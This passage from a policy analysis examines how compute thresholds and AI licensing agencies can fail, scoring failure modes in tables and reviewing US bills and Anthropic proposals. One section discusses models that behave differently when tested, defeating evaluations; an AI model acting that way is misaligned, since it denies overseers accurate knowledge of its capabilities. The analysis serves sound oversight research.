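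The forecast then divides the training total among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, for example, developers used 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP on models of between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP each. That is enough for 24 models at the bottom of the range or two at the top. The forecast lets the largest model's share of the total vary because the results depend heavily on that model's size.

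| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The April 2025 counts come from Epoch's data. An increase from 30 models to 165 in less than four years is about 36 new models a year, while the agency in the example regime can review 20.

The actual workload could be smaller or larger than the forecast suggests. Some of the models will never go on sale in the country concerned, and a law about general-purpose models may not apply to image or video generators. But the forecast draws on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. It also leaves out companies that modify somebody else's model, and these companies may have duties of their own. Kumar and Manning regard their median as closer to a lower bound for models far below the frontier.

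Regulators have a reason to raise a compute threshold as more models cross it, but also a reason to lower it as training becomes more efficient. The draft treaty's notes estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. A regulator that had lowered its threshold tenfold to include DeepSeek-V3 would thus have covered roughly two to three times as many models, and it probably had no particular reason to examine most of them.

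A threshold can instead move with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. This would suit an agency that can handle 20 models a year. But two models had passed 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, so the moving threshold would already have been above 10^25 FLOP, and even further above DeepSeek-V3's training compute than a fixed threshold of 10^25. A developer would also have to know its rivals' training compute to work out whether the law covered its own model.

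### Proxies that stop working

A law uses a proxy when it regulates something easy to measure in place of what lawmakers care about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as pragmatic compromises between the two. A speed limit, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. Some drivers are safe above it and some are dangerous below it, but "do not exceed 55" is much easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely".

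*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article, uses "misspecification" for cases where a proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. The rule may then be underinclusive, missing things it should cover, or overinclusive, covering things it shouldn't. The article predicts that compute thresholds will become both fairly quickly. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to train models above the threshold, while models below it become more capable. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

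The article's closest precedent is US export controls on supercomputers, which also counted operations, though per second rather than in total. In 1991 the controls applied above 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, and by the end of 2000 it was 85 billion, about 436 times the original.

Those revisions kept the rule from covering ordinary computers for a while, but it still measured the performance of single machines. In the late 1990s, engineers learned to link many permitted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. No limit on single machines could then keep that much computing power from a determined buyer, yet the controls stayed in force until 2006. An analyst reviewing an AI threshold should therefore check separately whether the number is set at the wrong level and whether it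 measures the wrong thing, because revising the number fixes only the first problem.

### Capability that training compute leaves out

A training-compute figure depends on several assumptions. In *Thomson* (2026), one developer multiplied the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their maximum operations per second, and the share of that maximum they achieved. This gave 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its larger model. Assuming a uniform 30% share would have made the figure 2.2 times lower. That difference hardly matters for a model so far below the 10^25 threshold, but it could decide whether the law applies to a model near it.

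A more serious problem is that the calculation omits training after pre-training. Until recently, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended counting only that stage. They noted that fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of.

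Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff of Google DeepMind, describes how reasoning training, a later stage in which a model learns to work through problems at length, can greatly improve a model with little added compute. OpenAI's o1 was probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. Its score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems, though part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answered. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Compute for reasoning training was also growing about tenfold every three to five months.

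Adding up the compute from all the stages would still treat every operation as equally useful. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap that leading models normally take about a year to cover. A regulator that ranked the two by training compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above the more capable GPT-5.

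Regulators can also easily miss the compute used to produce a model's training material. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of its training compute, and regulators typically count only the smaller run. Developers also train models on text written by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing this text took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate this synthetic data, while the revoked US order did not. Neither counts the compute used to build the separate models that grade answers during training.

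*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to reach advanced capability below a training threshold, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. Three of them start from existing models: a developer can fine-tune a smaller one, reuse parts of one, or expand one. If the law counts only the new developer's own operations, the total excludes the compute used to train the original model.

The fourth way is to use more compute when running the model. A user can have it answer the same question many times and keep the best answer, or let it reason for much longer. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that this could give a model trained on 10^24 FLOP a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite measured cases in *Position*. With one new technique, a very small model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as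 OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

Tools also make models more capable. Goemans and colleagues describe Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such system to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Designs like this cost little compared with pre-training, and anyone can copy them once they are public. A model might therefore become more dangerous after the agency has licensed it, without any further training.

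According to Epoch's article, governments could keep up by updating their thresholds if better pre-training methods were the only change. But when the sources of capability also change, a new threshold is unlikely to be enough.

### Revising the number

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. It sets no date, and Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it gives no formula for the adjustment.

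The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, when *Beyond Training* listed it as in force. By then the efficiency estimates implied that it was well out of date, but it is hard to call this a clear breach of the duty, because the Commission would have to decide whether to raise or lower the number. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, although efficiency alone would justify lowering it. Good arguments for both changes make it easy for an official to make neither.

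In the United States, how quickly a rule can be updated depends largely on who has the power to change it. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait 30 days before the final version takes effect, though it can sometimes avoid these steps. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned its products to stay within the limits. A year later the department extended the rule to the new chips, and its changes took effect in less than a week. By contrast, an AI bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require a joint resolution of Congress to change the definition of the models it covers.

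A faster procedure also has a drawback. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, and a threshold that can change within a week might impose duties on a run already in progress. The example regime could avoid this by applying each new threshold only to runs that start after it is published.

A fixed review date would help, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. The article also recommends stating the rule's purpose in the rule itself. In the example regime, reviewers could test the threshold against a purpose such as "to cover models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm". Without a stated purpose, they might confirm that the agency had applied the threshold correctly but not learn whether it still worked.

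### The threshold as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made the best-known case against compute thresholds. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training*, Hooker calls them shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability and ignore improvements made when a model is in use. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer from the AI company Cohere, cites growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

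Heim and Koessler reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. They would use it only as an initial filter and base the developer's obligations on later tests. They also find no other measure as easy to obtain before training begins. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage arrangement, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that the threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

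The reply deals well with overinclusion. If the filter catches 165 models and most are harmless, the second stage can release them, provided that developers have to do little at the first stage. Notifying the agency unnecessarily is a fairly small burden. In the example regime, however, the threshold does much more than filter models, because a developer that crosses it must also wait for a licence.

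The two-stage approach deals less well with underinclusion. A model that the first stage misses never reaches the second, however good the tests there are. If efficiency triples each year, a model with the capability that once took 10^25 FLOP can be 27 times below the threshold after three years. Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken the link between compute and risk, but they expect the change to be gradual. That is a fair description if efficiency triples each year, but if it grows sixteenfold, the threshold is off by a factor of 16 after one year, which leaves little time for a normal legislative process to update it.

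How serious such a miss is depends on the threshold's purpose. A compute threshold still works reasonably well for finding the first model with a new and dangerous capability, because new capabilities tend to appear first in models trained with a lot of compute. Developers and governments can then prepare defences before models trained with less compute catch up. But Hooker's criticism is decisive if the aim is to find every model with that capability, because the threshold misses those later models.

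DeepSeek-V3 weakens the defenders' case even on the narrower aim, because it performed nearly as well as the leading models with less than a thirtieth of the compute of the two largest known runs. GPT-5 is less of a problem for them, because a filter set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would still have included it. Compute therefore seems good enough to find most leading models, but a regime that relied on it alone would miss some important ones.

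### Other ways to decide who is covered

An agency could instead measure effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. A threshold in these units would stay at the same capability without amendment. But the agency would need to know the annual efficiency multiplier, g, and published estimates range from 2 to 50, which is too wide for a legal test. Two experts could disagree by a factor of 25 about the effective compute of a model trained one year after the starting date.

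Article 51 already allows designation by capability, which serves the rule's aim more directly than a compute threshold does. An agency might find candidates using the scale developed by Ho and colleagues, which needs only published benchmark scores. But the scale reduces capability to one number, so it could miss a model that is average overall but unusually good at biology. Developers can also train for the benchmarks. The main drawback is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so capability tests can add models to the list but cannot replace the early warning that compute provides.

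A law can set a separate, lower threshold for narrow dangers. The revoked US order applied at 10^26 operations in general but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold covers small specialised models without covering every small chatbot, as long as legislators can name the dangerous field in advance.

Tests based on revenue or user numbers can spare small companies and universities from the rules as training gets cheaper, and user numbers help identify models whose failures would affect many people. But these tests don't catch a capable model from a small company, and a revenue exemption would exempt that model even if it exceeded the compute threshold. Neither figure is available for a new product before its release. A revenue test is therefore safer for reducing the duties of companies already covered than for deciding which companies to cover.

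Legislators can also attach the duties to companies. Epoch and Goemans et al. both suggest rules for organisations to complement rules for models. A company that trains a large model, distils it into a smaller one and then builds tools around it would have to manage the risks of all three, and the agency would not have to decide which operations belong to which model. But company rules do not cover an outsider who downloads a published model and improves it, or a customer who builds a powerful system on top of a licensed one.

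For that reason, Goemans and colleagues also want developers to test what a user with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. In the example regime, the agency could require tests with common tools and a stated budget for compute during use. The result would still be an estimate, because developers cannot anticipate everything users will try. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose monitoring models after release and reassessing them as methods improve.

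### Rows T1 to T4

The four rows for the example regime below all concern the law's coverage. The last also belongs to the function "revise the rule", for which the regime has no provision.

| Row | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: efficiency | A model with the capability that 10^25 FLOP used to buy stays below the threshold | Better training methods | The developer releases a dangerous model without notification or review | None | Let the agency cover a model by decision when its test results reach a stated level |
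| T2: growing count | The threshold covers models that are no longer unusual | Cheaper chips and larger budgets | Harmless models wait for licences | None | Keep notification, but exempt models similar to ones already reviewed from the full licence |
| T3: unmeasured capability | The compute count misses the source of a model's dangerous capability | Distillation, reuse of models, tools, and compute spent during use | The model escapes review, or becomes more capable after it | None before release; incident reports if the model is covered | Place duties on companies, and test models with tools and extra compute |
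| T4: no revision | The threshold stays the same after it stops serving its purpose | The law gives nobody the power or duty to change it | The gaps in T1 and T2 grow every year | None | Give the agency the power to change the number, a yearly deadline, and a duty to publish its reasons |

The scores below use the ten-point scales and the carmakers' priority table from the AIAG and VDA handbook. They are illustrative judgements, except for the occurrence scores of 10, which follow from the regime's text or from the trends.

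| Row | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 630 | High |
| T2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 100 | Medium |
| T3 | 9 | Blank | 9 | 81 to 810 | High unless occurrence is 1 |
| T4 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 360 | High |

T1 gets 10 for occurrence because efficiency rises in all the estimates. Its detection score is 7 because the agency hears nothing about the model before release, though it might notice published benchmark results afterwards. The severity score depends on the capability being dangerous. If several years of reviews showed that such models did little harm, the severity score would fall, and raising the threshold would become a better response than extending the law's reach. Heim and Koessler give evidence of low harm as one reason to raise a threshold.

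T2 is easy to detect, since the agency can count its own notifications. A team from a small AI company might well score T2's severity above 5, because a delay of several months could use up the company's money.

The occurrence score for T3 is blank because nobody has established how many dangerous models get their capability from something the compute count leaves out. The agency could start to estimate this by taking the most capable models on public benchmarks each year and checking how many were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and why. It can treat T3 as a high priority in the meantime, because the handbook's table gives high priority to failures this severe and hard to detect, even when they are rare.

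T4 scores 4 for detection because anyone can see that the threshold has not changed, but showing that it should have changed takes some analysis. Its severity is the same as T1's because the effect is the same. T4 has its own row because it needs a different remedy. An agency could fix T1 for a year by correcting the threshold once, but the failure would return the next year if the law still made nobody responsible for checking the threshold.

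## How a licensing body can fail

A compute threshold only selects models. In the example regime, an agency then has to decide whether each selected model is safe enough to release, and how well it decides is limited by how well its staff understand the models.

### One application, from filing to update

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and applies for a licence. Missing expertise can affect the application at five stages:

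| Stage | What reviewers need to be able to do | What they do if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Notice which tests the application leaves out | Check only that no section is blank |
| Testing | Repeat the most important tests and add their own | Accept the developer's summary |
| Decision | Judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable | Apply the limits that the developer set for itself |
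| Conditions | Predict whether a safeguard, such as a filter on questions about weapons, will hold up against determined users | Copy the safeguards that the developer proposed |
| Later changes | Tell a harmless update from one that makes the old test results worthless | Let the licence cover every update, or demand a new application for each |

The testing stage matters most because the decision and the conditions both depend on it. If the reviewers cannot repeat a test, the agency has only the developer's account to rely on, and the licence adds official approval without any new information.

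A complete application is weak evidence by itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He claims that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 but follows a different one.

Later changes are difficult to define. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, counts a change as a "substantial modification" if it is significant enough to require a new risk assessment. Somebody therefore has to understand the change before they can tell whether it needs assessing, although the bill tells officials to write more detailed criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes another approach to medical devices that use AI. Its "predetermined change control plans" cover devices that evolve after they go on sale, according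 to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). An AI licence could work similarly, with the developer describing its planned updates in the application and filing again only for other changes.

### Why missing expertise is hard to detect

Missing expertise gets a high detection score, meaning it is hard to detect, because the reviewer is the main control in a licensing process. A reviewer who does not understand a model well enough to judge it will usually also fail to see that the judgement was wrong.

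The agency's records do not reveal the problem either. If we ignore safe models refused by mistake, the number of refusals in a year is:

refusals = d × s

Here d is the number of dangerous models among the applications, and s is the share of them that the reviewers recognise. The agency can count its refusals, but it knows neither d nor s. Two very different agencies can therefore have the same record, as in this invented example:

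| | Dangerous applications a year | Share recognised | Refusals a year | Dangerous models licensed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled agency | 0.5 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Unskilled agency | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

After five years, each agency has refused two models, but the unskilled one has licensed eight dangerous ones. Incident reports might reveal the difference, but only after the models were in use and if somebody traced the harm back to them.

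An unskilled reviewer does no harm in a year when every application is safe, so the failure can stay hidden. The US Department of Defense's rule for hidden failures therefore requires the analyst filling in the table's row for unskilled reviewers to assume that a dangerous application arrives.

An agency could measure s directly by having outside specialists give ten models a known dangerous ability and submit them as ordinary applications. The skilled agency above would recognise six or more of the ten about 97% of the time, and the unskilled one would recognise four or fewer about as often. But ten full reviews would take up half the agency's yearly capacity, so it would probably have to spread them over several years or use shorter tests.

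### Where the expertise would come from

*From Principles to Rules* assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. It still considers them better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules, and it urges governments to build regulatory capacity quickly. But reviewers must judge adequacy at the testing and decision stages, so the advice works only if governments build that capacity in time.

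American drafts have mostly specified a regulator's duties in more detail than its staffing. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the office. The new official would have 180 days to complete three sets of regulations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A separate text from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the same department, under a different under secretary. If Congress passed both, the two offices might compete for the same few specialists.

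The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a policy blueprint from OpenAI, arguing that its obligations look like a list but form a sequence whose prerequisites nobody has stated. The blueprint relies on a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for evaluating AI models.

To judge whether CAISI, the EU AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute has the prerequisites in place, it helps to know how many of its staff can build and run tests for dangerous capabilities, the most it may pay them, and which versions of each model they can access. A headcount would not show this. Model access matters because a tester who can use only the public version may learn how well its filters work but not what the model could do without them.

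Even companies that agree to outside evaluation limit evaluators' access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Thezvi credits them with letting evaluators in but reports that they give less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A licensing agency could demand more access than a volunteer evaluator can, but only if its staff know what to ask for.

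### Models that behave differently when tested

Repeating a test protects the agency against a dishonest or careless applicant, but not against a model that behaves differently when tested. Rost argues that even full access to a model's internal numbers and training logs does not solve this problem.

Rost compares six existing arrangements for governing AI and suggests that disclosure works for simple systems, whose secrets are commercial, but stops working as systems become more capable than their overseers. The comparison is only suggestive, because one person made all the ratings and the youngest and weakest institutions govern the most capable systems. Either the systems' capability or the institutions' youth and weakness could therefore explain the pattern.

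The table lists this problem, with its own remedy, as a second cause in the row about missing expertise. Skilled reviewers can make tests look more like ordinary use and compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour after release. If the two differ in ways that matter for safety, the agency needs the power to suspend the licence, which it lacks in the example regime.

### Delay and wrongful refusal

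If a licensing body receives 30 applications a year but can review only 20, it will have a backlog of 30 models after three years. A new applicant will then wait 18 months for a decision, and by then the model will probably be out of date.

The delay depends on how many models the threshold covers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which supports prior approval, estimates that regulators would deal with five to ten very large companies, each carrying out a major training run only once or twice a year. The agency could handle those five to 20 runs a year. But the estimate dates from 2024 and assumes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that rises over time, while the example regime's threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP.

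Some delay can be deliberate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes limits on how quickly AI systems can improve their successors. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones, which the authorities could extend considerably, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, the Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A fixed wait lets developers plan, unlike a growing queue, but it improves safety only if someone examines the model in the meantime.

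An agency can also refuse safe models. When dangerous models are rare, most of its refusals can be mistakes even if its tests are fairly accurate. Suppose the tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If two of 20 applications are dangerous, the agency will on average refuse 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, so half its refusals are mistakes. If only one of the 20 is dangerous, about two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes.

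Wrongful refusals are easier to suspect than to prove. The developer will object whether or not its model is safe, and users never find out what they missed. The best evidence may come from another country that allows the same model without anything going wrong. Wrongful refusals can also make people less safe because, as Amodei argues, well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones.

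### Capture and entrenchment

Capture by industry is a frequent cause of failure in van der Heijden's review of regulatory failures. An AI licensing agency would be exposed to capture because it would depend on developers for access to models and compete with them for staff. A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid difficult decisions, even if nobody offers a bribe.

Developers are also proposing the rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own regulations on every leading AI company, and reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. President Trump has asked when industry leaders ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

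Even a sincere proposal can entrench large companies. Amodei's proposals do not look like a simple attempt to get lenient treatment, since he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. But if a licence cost $5 million, it would take 10% of a $50 million AI budget and 0.05% of a $10 billion one.

The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by reserving its heaviest duties for "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. But like any revenue test, this threshold can miss a dangerous model from a smaller company.

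### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An understaffed agency can let others do its assessments. For example, US aviation law has long allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the agency's behalf but stay on the company's payroll.

Boeing's 737 MAX was certified under this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

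*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the software in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the result, and none reported it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

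These representatives had the knowledge that a licensing agency might lack, but they worked for the company that stood to lose if they reported the problem. Hiring better engineers for the same posts would not have removed this conflict of interest, which was the cause.

According to the inquiry, FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, which is closer to capture than to delegation. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A table for the FAA would need a separate row for that decision, because by then the agency had the information and did not act on it.

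### Assessors whom developers choose and pay

The FRONTIER Act would delegate assessment to private firms called independent verification organizations, which the Commerce Department would license. Each very large developer would have to retain one to assess its safety practices continuously. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

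Supporters say this would address the government's lack of staff. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that the bill draws on industry specialists' expertise and greater capacity, while the department sets the criteria. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, adds that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can revise a statute.

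The bill avoids the worst feature of the Boeing arrangement, because the assessors would not be the developer's employees. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and would lose its licence if it stopped being independent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on the verifiers' independence every year.

If developers choose which verifier to hire, a strict verifier can lose business to a lenient one. Suppose five verifiers recognise 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of dangerous models. If the department assigned them at random, they would recognise 70% on average. If every developer chose the most lenient firm, the rate would be 50%, although all five held valid licences. The department could prevent this by assigning the verifiers itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

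The threat of losing a licence pushes verifiers towards strictness, but it may also lead them to report too many weaknesses. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. It keeps the licence if its report identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A cautious verifier could protect itself by reporting every weakness it can think of. The department would then have to work out which ones were serious, which again takes expertise inside government.

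### What the American proposals make subject to approval

Several proposals were circulating in the United States in late 2026, and people often discuss them together as "licensing". They differ in what would need permission:

| Proposal | What it makes subject to approval | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The verifiers. No model needs a licence, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend one that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees |
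| Sanders–Casar bill | Nothing, because it would permanently ban developing or deploying "superintelligence" | Announced on 3 September; Casar was promoting the bill on 30 November |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Release depends on taking part in a federal testing programme, but not on a passing result | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| Anthropic's framework | Release: models would have to undergo outside tests, and an agency could block them or withdraw them from the market | Company proposal from June 2026 |
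| Amodei's principles | Release, training and internal use, each of which the government could block | Outline in an essay of 30 November |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the FRONTIER Act's introduction and referral. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and considered a floor vote possible in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects AI regulation to change when the Democrats take control of both chambers that month, because their leaders have supported calls for legislation.

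The FRONTIER Act is closer to inspection than to licensing, because a dangerous model stays in use if the Commerce Department does nothing. A provisional order to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic risk, so new state laws could not act as a backup when the federal agency missed something.

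Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further than licensing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar: "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Under a ban, officials would not have to decide whether to grant a licence, but they would still have to decide which systems match or exceed human cognitive abilities. If they misjudged a system's abilities, a ban would fail for the same reason as a licence.

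Anthropic's June framework would require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate these risks. Amodei compared it with the FAA's inspection of aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026).

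Amodei's November proposals would demand the most from an agency. To control the speed of progress, he suggests the government could either cap the compute used for AI research and development or block models whose capabilities pass certain levels without matching improvements in safety. He prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer. That is a good reason, but the second option requires officials to measure both capability and safety, while they can enforce a cap by counting operations.

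### The cases for and against a licence

The main argument for a licence is that it keeps a model off the market while the agency is uncertain or slow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that governments already require prior approval for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. It also argues that the burden would be modest, because developers already plan large training runs carefully and assess the risks.

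Supporters can also point to the FDA, which by early 2025 had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong because it reviews evidence before sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can order recalls or withdraw authorisation. But most of these devices do one narrow task, such as reading a type of scan, and none used generative AI. The record therefore shows that approval can work when reviewers understand the product.

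In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, and Carson Ezell consider whether FDA-style approval would suit AI. They define approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on experiments with the product, and they see several reasons why it fits AI badly. The product is hard to define when developers keep changing a model and customers build on it. Nobody can yet put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and the risks may spread beyond the original user. They do not rule out approval, however, and they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules and better tests, which could make it more practical later.

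In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues compare licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. They ask who in government would enforce such rules, how to keep their scope from growing, and which standards officials would apply when experts do not agree on how to measure trustworthy AI. The lack of an agreed standard is most damaging for licensing, because an agency can receive a disclosure without one but cannot give an applicant a good reason for refusing a licence.

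The critics are right that a licence is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A licence from an agency that can't judge safety may be worse than none if customers take it as proof that a system is safe. This is a stronger reason to build expertise first than to abandon approval. Until then, the agency could require a full licence only for dangers its staff can test for, and use notification and monitoring for the rest.

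### Rows L1 to L5

In the example regime, the agency does its own reviews, so row L4 applies only if the legislature lets private assessors do some of them. That would be an obvious response to the backlog in L2. Row L5 applies only if the regime also aims to ensure that safe models get a licence.

| Row | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: expertise | The agency licenses a dangerous model in good faith | Reviewers cannot repeat the tests, or the model behaves differently when tested | The public uses a dangerous model that carries official approval | None before release; incident reports afterwards | Plant models with known dangers, and give the agency full access and the power to suspend licences |
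| L2: delay | The agency decides too late | 30 applications meet a capacity of 20 reviews | Developers wait up to 18 months after three years | None | Set a deadline for decisions, and tie the number of reviewers to the number of applications |
| L3: capture | The agency puts the developers' interests first | Reliance on developers for access, information and future jobs | The agency licenses models that its own specialists would refuse | None | Publish the specialists' advice beside each decision, and restrict moves to companies they have reviewed |
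| L4: paid assessors | An assessor plays down or withholds a serious problem | The developer chooses and pays the assessor | The agency relies on a misleading report | None | Assign assessors at random, pay them from a levy, and repeat a sample of their tests |
| L5: wrongful refusal | The agency refuses a safe model | False alarms in testing, or fear of blame | Users lose a useful model and the developer loses its investment | None | Require written reasons, and allow a quick appeal to independent specialists |

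The scores below are illustrative and use the same scales and priority table as rows T1 to T4.

| Row | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 9 | Blank | 9 | 81 to 810 | High unless occurrence is 1 |
| L2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 50 | Medium |
| L3 | 9 | Blank | 8 | 72 to 720 | High unless occurrence is 1 |
| L4 | 9 | Blank | 7 | 63 to 630 | High unless occurrence is 1 |
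| L5 | 6 | Blank | 6 | 36 to 360 | Low to high |

L1 scores 9 for detection rather than 10 because incident reports may eventually reveal some mistakes. Captured decisions are slightly easier to detect, since outsiders can see when officials move to the industry and specialists inside the agency may object. L4 is easier still to detect because an assessor leaves test records that others can check.

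L2 is the only row with an occurrence score, which is derived from the regime's own figures. It overlaps with T2, where the threshold covers too many harmless models and they fill the queue. If the agency addressed T2 by exempting a third of its 30 applications, it could review the remaining 20 on time, and L2's occurrence score would fall sharply.

For L1, planted models would supply the missing score. For L4, the agency could repeat a random sample of the assessors' tests and count the serious problems they had left out. L3 is harder to measure, but as a first indication the agency could check how often managers overrule their specialists, and whether they nearly always do so in the developer's favour. L5 would take the longest, because the agency would have to follow refused models that other countries allowed, and even a good record there would not prove the refusal was wrong.

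## How reporting duties go unenforced

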